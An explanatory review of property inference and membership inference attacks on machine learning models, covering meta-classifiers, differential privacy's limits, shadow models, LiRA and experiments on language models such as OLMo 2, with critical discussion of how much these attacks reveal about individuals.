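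Even a perfect result on the Google SVMs would show less about trained weights than the speech result does. Support vectors are training records, so an attacker who has them can inspect part of the data directly. The meta-classifier then only has to recognize Google flows among those records, which would be useful to a competitor but requires no inference from weights. In the speech experiment, however, the rows contained only means and variances computed from many recordings.

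In both experiments, also, either all or none of the relevant data had the property. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were strongly biased and that the resulting classifiers would probably perform too badly for anyone to sell. They wrote that attacking a commercial product would only require adjusting the training sets to more complex properties, but they did not test this. A rival would more likely want to know whether 10% or 30% of a product's speakers were Indian, and the experiments don't show whether the attack could distinguish these cases.

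### Clustering with added noise

Ateniese and colleagues also claimed that differential privacy is ineffective against their attack. They argued that if the owner adds noise to the data before training, the attacker learns about the altered data, which is what the classifier was trained on. If the owner adds noise to the classifier's answers, an attacker who has the program can switch that step off. This second case is not really a failure of differential privacy, because the guarantee covers only what the owner releases after adding noise. If the owner hands over the exact parameters, individual records have no guarantee either.

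The remaining option is to add noise during training. The researchers argued that this could not help much because the classifier still has to learn to label its training data correctly. They tested it with k-means, an algorithm that sorts records into k clusters:

1. Choose k starting points, called centroids.
2. Assign each record to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the records assigned to it.
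4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centroids stop moving.

The private version used SuLQ, a framework that Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Privacy*, designed to protect individual database entries by adding noise to every answer computed from the data. As Su, Cao and colleagues (2015) explain in *Differentially Private k-Means Clustering*, each repetition of private k-means adds noise to the number of records in each cluster and to the sum of their values, then divides the noisy sum by the noisy count to get the cluster's average. The number of repetitions must be fixed in advance because each one uses part of the total privacy allowance, ε.

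Ateniese and colleagues ran ordinary and private k-means on 70 training sets, again with and without Google traffic, and plotted the centroids. With both algorithms, the centroids lay in visibly different places depending on whether the data included Google traffic. They concluded that an attacker could easily tell the two cases apart despite the noise added by private k-means.

This experiment is weak evidence because the paper reports no accuracy for the attack and does not state how much noise the private version used. Very weak noise would have produced similar plots while protecting hardly anything, so the plots alone do not show that the attack succeeds when there is enough noise to protect individuals.

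The conclusion nevertheless follows from how the noise works. Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 web flows, with durations on a scale from −1 to 1. The average is 0.3 if the flows went to Google and 0.5 if they went elsewhere, so the sums are 300 and 500. For one measurement and five repetitions, Su and colleagues' formula gives noise with a typical size of

(1 + 1) × 5 / ε

which is 10 when ε = 1. Removing one flow changes the count by 1 and the sum by at most 1, and noise of size 10 easily hides such a change. But the same noise moves the centroid by only about 0.01, so an attacker can still tell 0.3 from 0.5. Blum and colleagues in fact intended the noise to be much smaller than the ordinary sampling error, so that analysts could still learn about the data as a whole.

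None of this contradicts the guarantee, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, extends it to groups, for which the limit grows exponentially with size:

limit for a group of k records = e^(kε)

With ε = 1, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7. For ten records the limit is about 22,000, and for the 1,000 flows above it is so large that it rules out almost nothing. Lowering ε to 0.001 would bring the limit for all 1,000 flows back to 2.7, but the noise would then have a typical size of 10,000, compared with sums of 300 and 500, so the clusters would be useless.

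Differential privacy leaves a training set's overall properties visible by design, because Dwork regards disclosing facts about large groups as the purpose of a statistical database. Ateniese and colleagues were right that differential privacy doesn't protect against their attack. But they also called a differentially private system "utterly insecure in our model", which is easy to misread as a claim that the guarantee fails. Their experiment doesn't show that, because it didn't test whether an attacker can learn about a single flow.

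### A definition and a defense

The paper showed that property inference is possible in principle, most convincingly for the speech recognizer. It also introduced the method of training a meta-classifier on reference models, which Suri and Evans later found in every attack they reviewed. Ateniese and colleagues said they were not trying to formally define the new kind of leak or provide a defense.

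A definition is difficult because a classifier is supposed to reflect its training data. Suri and Evans addressed this in 2021 with a guessing game. The attacker names two ways of altering a known distribution, for example by making all or none of the web traffic Google's. The trainer picks one at random, draws a training set from the altered distribution and trains a model on it. The attacker sees the model and guesses which alteration the trainer picked. For the Google example,

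advantage = | Pr[guess "Google" when it was Google] − Pr[guess "Google" when it was not] |

An attacker who learns nothing from the model has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. If each row of the first speech test counted as one round, with "Indian" in place of "Google", the advantage would be 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. The game is about the distribution the data came from, whereas membership inference is about the particular records drawn from it. The game defines success but does not settle whether the owner is entitled to keep the fact secret.

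Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, had already defined what a defense should achieve. The data owner lists the facts to protect, such as whether a hospital's mortality rate is above some level, and the released result must be almost equally likely whether each fact is true or false. Unlike in differential privacy, the noise has to hide a change in a whole column of the data instead of in one row.

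*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) tested noise of this kind against a meta-classifier. The attacker had to tell from published statistics whether 45% or 55% of the records had a certain income property, a much finer distinction than all or none. The attack was right 75% of the time without the noise and close to 50% with it, about the same as guessing. The test used samples of only 100 records and published statistics rather than a trained classifier. The owner also had to know beforehand which property to hide.

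## What can later attacks learn about a training set as a whole?

The 2013 attack worked on speech recognizers and support vector machines, but it does badly on neural networks, because one and the same network can have many different lists of parameters. Suppose a clinic predicts a patient's stay from the number of earlier admissions, x, using a network with two neurons in its middle layer:

prediction = 0.5 × ReLU(3x − 1) + 2 × ReLU(x + 2)

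Swapping the two neurons doesn't change any prediction, since the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. But it changes the list of the neurons' weights and biases from (3, −1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 3, −1). A layer with 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and which one training produces depends on the random starting weights.

Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Lessons Learned* that a meta-classifier given the raw list has to find the same pattern in a different place in each reference model. A rule such as "mostly elderly if the first weight is above 2" would test one neuron in one model and an unrelated neuron in the next. Wu and colleagues mention that the large number of parameters also makes the reference models and the meta-classifier hard to train.

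### Treating a layer as a set

Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*, tried two remedies. One was to sort each layer's neurons into a standard order before making the list. The other, which worked better, was to treat the layer as a set. A small network φ turns each neuron's weights and bias into a few features, and the meta-classifier adds these up over the layer:

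layer summary = φ(neuron 1) + φ(neuron 2) + …

Another network, ρ, combines all the layer summaries and predicts the property. The meta-classifier learns both φ and ρ from the reference models. For example, if φ multiplied a neuron's weight by its bias, the clinic's layer would give 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1 whichever neuron came first.

The experiments covered census records, handwritten digits, celebrity faces and hardware performance counters, which count events inside a processor. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that meta-classifiers that used the raw list were 55% to 77% accurate in most experiments, while the set-based ones reached 85% to 100%. In two case studies, Ganju and colleagues inferred properties that had little to do with the model's task. A classifier that recognized smiles leaked the relative attractiveness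 of the people in its training photographs, and the bitcoin classifier revealed whether machines had been patched.

Some of these accuracies are too high. One census result fell from 97% to 62% in Suri and Evans' stricter test, which used no shared data. Another census result held up in the same test, where the attack could still distinguish with 99.9% accuracy between training sets with no white people and sets with 87% white people.

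Stock and colleagues' own experiments show how sharing data between reference and target models can inflate a result. Their meta-classifier distinguished census models trained on equal numbers of men and women from models trained on twice as many men as women, with 99.3% accuracy. But they had built only one data set of each kind, and used it to train all 2,000 reference models and all 2,000 target models of that kind. The meta-classifier may have recognized which of the two data sets a model was trained on, rather than the ratio of men to women.

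### How finely a proportion can be told apart

In Suri and Evans' guessing game, how impressive a correct guess is depends on how far apart the two candidate distributions are. They therefore convert an attack's accuracy, ω, into a number of records. They ask how many records drawn directly from the training distribution would have been as useful to the attacker as the model:

n = ln(4ω(1 − ω)) / ln(r)

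When 50% women is compared with 60%, the smaller share divided by the larger is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for women and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for men, and r is the larger of these ratios, 0.83. An attack that guesses right 75% of the time then scores n = 1.6, and one that guesses right 95% of the time scores n = 9.1.

These values of n are too low because the formula starts from an upper limit on the accuracy that n records could give, and the accuracy from real records is below that limit. Someone who drew two records and counted the women would correctly tell whether the share of women was 50% or 60% only about 56% of the time, and would need about 45 records to be right 75% of the time. Suri and Evans conclude that most of their attacks were less accurate than the best possible test on two random records, but the formula gives only a minimum for n, so it doesn't support that comparison.

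They also trained meta-classifiers to estimate a proportion directly instead of choosing between two candidates. The table gives the typical error of these estimates (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Model's task | Property | Smallest difference told apart with 75% accuracy | Typical error of a direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income (census) | Share of women | 50 points | 23 points |
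| Predicting income (census) | Share of white people | 60 points | 30 points |
| Detecting smiles (celebrity faces) | Share of women | 50 points | 17 points |
| Recognizing gender (celebrity faces) | Share of young people | 60 points | 22 points |
| Estimating age from hand X-rays | Share of females | 20 points | 3 points |

Guessing 50% every time would give a typical error of about 32 points in the first four rows and 20 in the last. The attacker therefore learned almost nothing about race from the income model, but could estimate the share of females in the X-ray data almost exactly. Suri and Evans say they do not know why the X-ray model leaks so much more. One possible reason is that girls' bones mature earlier than boys', which would make sex directly relevant to the task.

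Suri and Evans trained the celebrity-face networks from scratch, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. To attack these networks, they extended the set method to convolutional layers. The order of filters in a layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, but the positions within a filter matter. The method therefore treats each filter as one member of the set and keeps its numbers in a fixed order. The attack worked, but only when the proportions it had to distinguish were very different.

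An attacker doesn't always need the weights. Suri and Evans also tried a test that uses only the model's accuracy on data from the two distributions and needs 50 reference models of each kind, instead of 800, to set its threshold. This test beat the meta-classifier in about 30% of their experiments. But on the X-ray model, the meta-classifier did far better than any test based on outputs.

Attacks on the census models were nearly always right when one of the data sets contained no women or no men. The 2013 experiments therefore tested an especially easy case, since all or none of the relevant data had the property.

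### Properties of a single batch

A finished model reflects everything it trained on, whereas an update in federated learning may come from a few dozen examples. Melis and colleagues used this difference to tell which batches contained people in sunglasses. Their attacker has the current shared model and photographs with and without the property to be detected. The attacker computes the updates that batches of these photographs would produce, trains a classifier to separate the two kinds, and applies it to another participant's updates. Each training example for this classifier requires one gradient computation, while Ganju and colleagues' method requires a whole trained model for each.

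The attacker also learns when a property appears in the training data. If 5% of a client's photographs show sunglasses and most of them come from one holiday, the finished model may reveal at most the 5% figure, but the updates can reveal the rounds in which the holiday pictures appeared. Melis and colleagues could detect when a particular person first appeared in the photographs used to train a gender classifier. In an active version of the attack, the attacker also trains their own copy of the model to recognize the property, which makes the shared model distinguish more clearly between data with and without it.

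Some attackers can also plant data before training. In one attack that Stock and colleagues describe, the attacker adds records that have the property but carry a false label, then estimates how common the property is from how often the trained model gives that label. *SNAP* also combines planted data with queries to the finished model, instead of training many reference models.

### Language models

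A language model can produce text that resembles its training data, so an attacker can generate many samples and count how many have a given property to estimate how common it is in that data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this on ChatDoctor, a dataset of patient-doctor conversations. They fine-tuned each model on 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, then tried to recover that share.

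In the first attack, Huang and colleagues gave the model three openings that a patient might write, such as a greeting and a mention of a medical question, and generated 2,000 texts from each. GPT-4o labeled the patient in each text as male, female or unclear. Their estimate was the share of women among the patients labeled male or female. For the second attack, they fine-tuned five or six reference models at each of seven proportions, measured how often words such as "his" and "ovaries" appeared in the models' output, and trained a meta-classifier to predict the proportion from these frequencies.

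The results depended heavily on which part of the conversation the model learned to predict. The table shows the average error for Llama 3, in percentage points.

| Method | Trained on the doctor's answers only | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the percentage | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| Counting in generated text | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Word frequencies with reference models | 8.8 | 3.9 |
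| Always answering 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Most clues to a patient's gender are in what the patient writes. When the loss covers only the doctor's answers, the gradients contain no term for predicting the patient's words, so the patients the trained model generates mostly resemble those from the original model, about 63% of whom were women. Counting the women among the generated patients then does no better than a constant guess. An attack based on word frequencies still reveals something, but it needs similar data and works much less well if the attacker doesn't know which public model the developer started from.

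Diagnoses appear on both sides of the conversation, so counting worked in both settings. With whole conversations, the estimates for Llama 3 were off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (5.1% of the data) and 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%). Before fine-tuning, the same procedure was off by 3.5 and 4.6 points, so the models had learned these shares from the private data. But the estimate for childbirth (10.6% of the data) was off by 4.6 points even after fine-tuning, perhaps because earlier safety training made the model avoid the subject.

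Counting requires no access to the weights, but an attacker who has them can generate as much text as they like. An attacker with only an adapter could do the same by attaching it to the public model, and could use the public model's own output as the baseline.

In 2026, the same four researchers reported weaker results in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*. They fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen 2.5, on medical calculations, of which 3%, 5% or 7% used a particular formula for kidney function. Estimates from counting were off by about 1.0 percentage point, hardly better than the 1.3 points from always guessing 5%.

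They also tried to hide the gender share in ChatDoctor models by training them further, after fine-tuning, until about half of the generated patients were women. This raised the counting attack's error from 3.5 points to between 13.6 and 17.4, no better than guessing. But the word-frequency attack's error rose only from 3.3 points to between 6.9 and 8.2, so the models' choice of words still revealed something about the gender share.

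Stock and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with weights. They adjusted trained classifiers until one meta-classifier could no longer infer the property, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Other meta-classifiers could still infer it from most of the adjusted models. The researchers suspect that such properties are spread so widely through the weights that nobody could remove them completely without badly damaging the model. If they are right, the failure of one attack is poor evidence that a property can't be inferred from a model.

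### Does a property of the whole set harm anyone?

In database research, disclosure has long meant linking an anonymous record to a person or determining a confidential value for a person. Domingo-Ferrer argues that property inference hardly threatens individuals because learning a property of the whole training set does neither. An attacker who discovers that a face generator was trained mainly on pictures of white men may embarrass the developer, but learns nothing private about any particular man in the pictures. To find out one patient's diagnosis, the attacker would need a different method, such as running a membership test on that patient's record with each possible diagnosis filled in.

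In a large data set, deleting one record barely changes the overall proportions, which supports his view. If 7,000 of 10,000 patients are women, removing any one patient changes the share of women by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The argument becomes weaker as the group gets smaller. Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for the phone whose data all describe its owner, and the same reasoning applies to groups of a few people. If a company trains a model on the health records of 12 employees, 11 of whom have the same sensitive diagnosis, anyone who learns that share and knows that a colleague is among the 12 can be 92% sure of the colleague's diagnosis. When everyone in a group has a property, learning this reveals it about each member, whatever the group's size. The census experiments suggest that such all-or-none properties can be the easiest to detect. However, the finished models in those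 experiments had trained on thousands of records, so it is unclear how well the attacks would work on a model trained on a dozen. A leak about such a small group is more likely to come from an update computed on a small batch than from a finished model.

Other harms don't depend on identifying anyone. Huang and colleagues describe a customer service model that reveals that a company mainly serves people on low incomes, which the company may regard as a business secret. They also mention a hospital that treats many patients with HIV and keeps this quiet to avoid stigma that could affect all its patients, including those without HIV. Stock and colleagues add a security risk, since a model that monitors a computer network might reveal which operating system most of the machines run, helping an attacker choose malware.

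Berthold (2025), in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, argues that an attacker who tests for many properties in turn might build a profile of the data detailed enough to trace its source, which could break data protection law. This is plausible for a hospital with an unusual mix of patients, but identifying the hospital does not by itself identify any patient.

Domingo-Ferrer's argument is compatible with most of these cases because it concerns whether releasing a model exposes individuals, so it gives a company no reason to think its trade secrets are safe. However, not every owner has a good claim to secrecy. Huang and colleagues warn that their defense could also hide demographic bias in training data that ought to be public. An auditor checking whether a hiring model had trained mostly on men's applications could use the same attack as a business rival.

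## How can anyone tell whether one record was in the training set?

A single average over thousands of people barely depends on any one person, so it is almost useless for deciding whether a given person is in the data. But many thousands of averages over the same people can together be enough to decide, as Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed for DNA in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*.

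Genetic studies of a disease examine hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Many studies published how common each variant was among their participants, but withheld the individual records, partly to protect the participants. Homer and colleagues' test asks whether a person's DNA is closer to the group's averages or to those of a reference population with similar ancestry. At each position it computes

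D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Y is the share of the person's two copies that have the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), P is the share in the reference population, and M is the share in the group. If the person is in the group, their DNA pulls M slightly towards Y, so D tends to be positive.

Suppose half of all copies in the population have a variant, and both of this person's copies do. Including them in a group of 100 people raises the group's expected share from 50% to 50.5%. Chance differences among the other 99 people typically move the actual share by about 3.5 percentage points, so one position reveals almost nothing. Averaging over 50,000 such positions that vary independently shrinks the chance variation to about 0.016 points, which makes the half-point shift unmistakable.

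Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from known donors. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, their test identified every contributor with no false positives, even when each had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged the contributors' parents and children. The researchers intended the test for forensics but pointed out that it would also work on the averages that disease studies publish. According to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by restricting access to such data.

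### Shadow models and the loss gap

A classifier's predictions can reveal whether a record was in its training set, because a model is often more confident about records it was trained on than about new ones. This difference varies from class to class, so in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained another classifier to recognize it.

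In a shadow-model attack, the attacker trains several shadow models on data similar to the target model's training data, using the same commercial service if the target came from one. The attacker chose the shadow models' training sets and so knows which records were members. The attacker labels the shadow models' predictions on members "in" and those on non-members "out", then trains one attack model per class to distinguish the two. An attacker without similar data can make some by starting with random records, altering them, and keeping the changes that raise the target's confidence in a class.

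Shokri and colleagues tested this on services sold by Google and Amazon, without knowing which algorithms the companies used. Each target model was trained on 10,000 purchase records to sort shoppers into types. The attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data, the attack was still 90% accurate on Google's service. On records of hospital stays in Texas, accuracy was above 70%.

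Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, came surprisingly close to this accuracy with a single threshold: call a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. An even simpler version of the idea calls a record a member whenever the model predicts its label correctly. If half the candidates are members, the accuracy of this rule is

½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy)

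If a model classifies all of its training records and 76% of new records correctly, a rule that labels every correctly classified record as a member of the training set would be right 62% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. The rule would also wrongly label 76% of non-members as members, so a positive result would be weak evidence of membership.

The loss threshold has a similar weakness. In Carlini and colleagues' test, it was no better than chance for the pictures with the lowest loss. A clear photograph of a truck has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. One threshold for all records therefore mostly separates easy records from hard ones.

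### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues instead ask how the model would treat this particular record if it had been in the training set, and how if it had not. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, has five steps:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Get each model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
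3. Fit one normal curve to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Query the target model and convert its confidence in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.

The conversion in step 2 is necessary because confidences pile up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a normal curve.

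Suppose the values average 2.0 with the record and 1.0 without it, both curves have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, and the target gives 2.2. In terms of confidence, the averages correspond to 88% and 73%, and the target's value to 90%. Because the spreads are equal, the ratio is

exp[((2.2 − 1.0)² − (2.2 − 2.0)²) / (2 × 0.5²)] = exp(2.8) ≈ 16

The observed confidence is 16 times as likely if the record was in the training set as if it was not. Differentially private training with ε = 1 would keep the true ratio below 2.8 for every record.

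Suppose an easy record has averages of 6.0 and 5.9 with the same spread, and the target gives 6.2. The target is 99.8% confident, but the ratio is only 1.1 because models that were not trained on the record are almost as confident. Yeom and colleagues' rule would rank this record far above the first.

LiRA is based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics that a threshold on the true likelihood ratio finds at least as many members as any other test with the same false positive rate. The true ratio compares the probability of getting the whole trained model with the record in the training set to the probability without it, and nobody can compute these. LiRA instead uses a single number from the model and assumes that this number is normally distributed in each case, so the lemma does not guarantee that LiRA is the best possible attack.

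For each attack in Carlini and colleagues' tests, the table shows the share of members it found at a false positive rate of 0.1% and its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes over WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The 2019 attack by Sablayrolles and others already used a separate threshold for each record, set halfway between the average losses of models trained with and without it.

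| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 59.4% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | – | 59.6% |
| Sablayrolles and others | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% | 56.3% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |

LiRA used 256 reference models here. The same models can be used to test every record, since each record can be included in the training sets of a random half of them. An offline version, which needs less compute, trains only models without the record and measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member. In the example above, the target's confidence of 2.2 is 2.4 standard deviations above the non-member average, and a non-member would score that high or higher about 0.8% of the time.

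Later tests suggest that these models were unusually easy to attack. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) first repeated the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained much as Carlini and colleagues had trained theirs. Its average loss on new pictures was 71 times its loss on training pictures, though its accuracy on the two differed by only six percentage points. LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They then trained with more varied image distortions, dropout and stronger weight decay. The loss ratio fell to 1.9, and LiRA found 2.7% of members at the same false positive rate. Accuracy on new pictures rose slightly, so a developer would have reason to make these changes anyway.

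### Do parameters reveal more than outputs?

All of these attacks use only the model's outputs. An attacker with the weights has far more information, but researchers disagree about how much of it helps show whether a record was in the training set.

Sablayrolles and others argued in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that under certain assumptions the loss is enough. Suppose training produces parameters θ with a probability proportional to exp(−total training loss / T), where T is a constant that reflects the randomness of training. Adding a record z to the training set adds its loss, ℓ(θ, z), to the total. With the other training records held fixed,

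Pr[θ if z was a member] / Pr[θ if z was not] = C × exp(−ℓ(θ, z) / T)

C depends on the records but not on θ, so the parameters affect the ratio only through the loss on z. An attacker with black-box access can compute that loss from the model's confidence.

Suri, Zhang and Evans objected in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) that stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch method developers actually use, does not produce parameters with these probabilities. In their analysis, the best test also depends on the curvature of the loss around the final weights, which requires white-box access to calculate.

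In practice, early white-box attacks gained little from access to the model's internals. In 2019, Nasr and others trained an attack model on a network's internal activations and its gradient for each record. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman et al., 2026) reports that the size of the gradient provided most of that attack's signal. This size largely duplicates the information in the loss, since a gradient shrinks along with the model's error. In *ImpMIA*'s tests on CIFAR-10, gradient size alone had an AUC of 0.81 but identified only 0.11% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

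ImpMIA uses the direction of the gradients as well. It relies on a mathematical result that, for certain networks trained until they fit their data, the final weights are approximately a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples:

θ ≈ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …

The attacker computes the gradient g for each record in a pool of candidates, then searches for the coefficients λ that best reproduce the weights. Members should get large coefficients and non-members small ones, although members far from the boundary between classes also get small ones. The attack needs no reference models.

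Golbari and colleagues compared ImpMIA with LiRA on CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs. When the attacker trained LiRA's reference models the same way as the target and all candidates came from the same source, LiRA found 7.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and ImpMIA found 3.7%. When the attacker did not know the training settings or what share of the candidates were members, and most non-members came from other data sets, LiRA found 2.3% and ImpMIA found 5.3%.

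An attack could score well on such a mixed pool by recognizing where a picture came from. The pool had 25,000 members and only 5,000 non-members from the same source, so an attack that recognized only the source would wrongly label about one non-member as a member for every five members it correctly identified. ImpMIA wrongly labeled about five non-members while correctly identifying 1,300 members, so it must have detected membership too.

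So the weights helped most when the attacker could not imitate the training procedure. When the attacker had good reference models, attacks that used only the outputs still worked better. ImpMIA works best when the pool contains the whole training set, which suits someone checking whether a developer used their data set but not someone checking for one neighbor's record. Golbari and colleagues say it remains competitive when the pool covers only 10% of the training set.

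### Language models

Training 256 reference models takes hours for small photographs but is infeasible for a large language model. Researchers therefore tried attacking language models without using reference models, and several reported AUCs of about 0.8.

Those studies had usually taken members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so the two groups differed in date as well as membership. A text that mentions an event from after the cutoff cannot have been in the training data, and subjects and vocabulary also change over time. Das and others found that simple classifiers that did not use the model could beat the published attacks on several of these benchmarks, which suggests that the attacks were at least partly detecting when a text was written. When members and non-members come from the same period and sources, such attacks often do little better than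 guessing.

That left open whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of sets of web pages. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack.

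For models trained with one pass over the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. The model with 85 million parameters was the easiest to attack, and the one with 1 billion had an AUC of only 0.553, so the AUC did not rise steadily with size. Among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores in one attack, 713 were members. To have a 90% chance of getting the model to produce even the easiest of these 713 to extract, an attacker would still need about 230,000 attempts.

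Repeating the training data raised the attack's AUC substantially. The AUC was 0.620 for a model with 44 million parameters trained for one pass over its data. It was 0.744 when the researchers instead trained the model for two passes over half of the data, which kept the total amount of training the same. But the second pass did not help the attack at very low false positive rates. A smaller data set could also raise the AUC without repetition, to 0.753 for a model with 140 million parameters trained on about a million texts.

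The figure of 0.7 therefore applies to one way of training and is not a general limit. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses almost 1,900 per parameter, which probably makes a typical passage harder to detect than in these experiments.

### A controlled test on OLMo 2

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used an even better reference model than Hayes and colleagues did. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, settings and random seed for OLMo 2, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training in the same order, but replaced a small part of the text with their own documents. The institute's released model then served as the reference, since it had been trained almost identically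 but had not seen those documents.

They first paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length, source and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. Their main results concern 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once.

Training on a document raised the model's probability for each of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to the document's partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is clear. But the gains varied so much from document to document that comparing the model with its twin gave an AUC of only 0.767 and found 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Attacks without any reference reached an AUC of at most 0.566, because they mainly ranked documents by how predictable they were.

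An attacker who sees a paper become more probable might also conclude that the model trained on it, when the model had only trained on similar papers. About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, a site for scientific papers, and arXiv papers that the researchers had not inserted also became more probable. This increase was nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) had already found that similar records get similar scores, and suggested that a positive result may point to a group of records instead of one.

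An attacker can partly correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each source, using non-members from that source. Separate thresholds raised the share of members found to 16.5% overall and to 52% for posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but the attack found only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Repetition in the training data helped the attack more. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 41% of arXiv papers that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, though each of these figures is based on only about 100 pairs.

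It is much easier to tell whether a model trained on a whole collection than on a single record. The average gain within a pair was 0.0221 on the researchers' scale, which is smaller than the spread of 0.0309. Averaging over 13 pairs divides the spread by √13, to 0.0086, so the gain is then 2.6 times the spread. Homer and colleagues' test relied on the same averaging, but over positions in the genome instead of documents. The table shows how the attack depends on the reference, and how many pairs a test needs to detect a collection 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

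| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 before the last stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different random order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

A publisher could use such a test to check whether a developer had trained on its articles, provided it had closely comparable articles that the developer had not used. Without a close match, the test can fail. Banaei and colleagues compared StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training set, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

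### Fine-tuned models

Records used for fine-tuning should be easier to detect than most pretraining text. Developers often make several passes over a small data set, which even an adapter may be able to store. The records are also the last thing the model trained on, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were generally more exposed. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents from early in the last stage lost about four fifths of their initial effect by the end, while those from near the end lost about a fifth. But the late documents had a smaller effect at first, because the learning rate was falling towards zero, so early and late documents ended up about equally detectable. Fine-tuning normally sets its own learning rate, so its records need not start with a smaller effect.

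Further training on other data does not necessarily remove the traces. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official procedure for turning OLMo 2 into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

A fine-tuned model can expose its private records more than its pretraining data and still expose them less than a new model would. Jebreel and colleagues found that, for someone with a small private data set, fine-tuning a public model was safer than training a new one. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 0.5% of the private training records of a fine-tuned classifier at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.7% for the best-protected classifier they trained from scratch. The fine-tuned classifier was also more accurate. It needed only five passes over the private pictures because it had already learned general visual features from public ones.

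### Can a positive answer be denied?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that even a correct membership attack proves little about a person. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbor Neil's record was in the training data. She knows details such as his age, job and postcode, and finds that a record matching them was a member. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record may belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data do cover everyone, Alice needs no attack to know that Neil is in them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that an attacker can be certain of a hidden attribute only when the data cover the whole population.

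The argument works well for records with a few common fields, but it is much weaker when the attacker has a record that almost nobody else shares, such as a photograph, a long medical history or a genome. In the two-person mixtures, Homer and colleagues' test confused people with their parents or children, but not with strangers. The attacker already knows what such a record contains, so any harm must come from what membership reveals beyond that. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that membership reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the data has the same disease.

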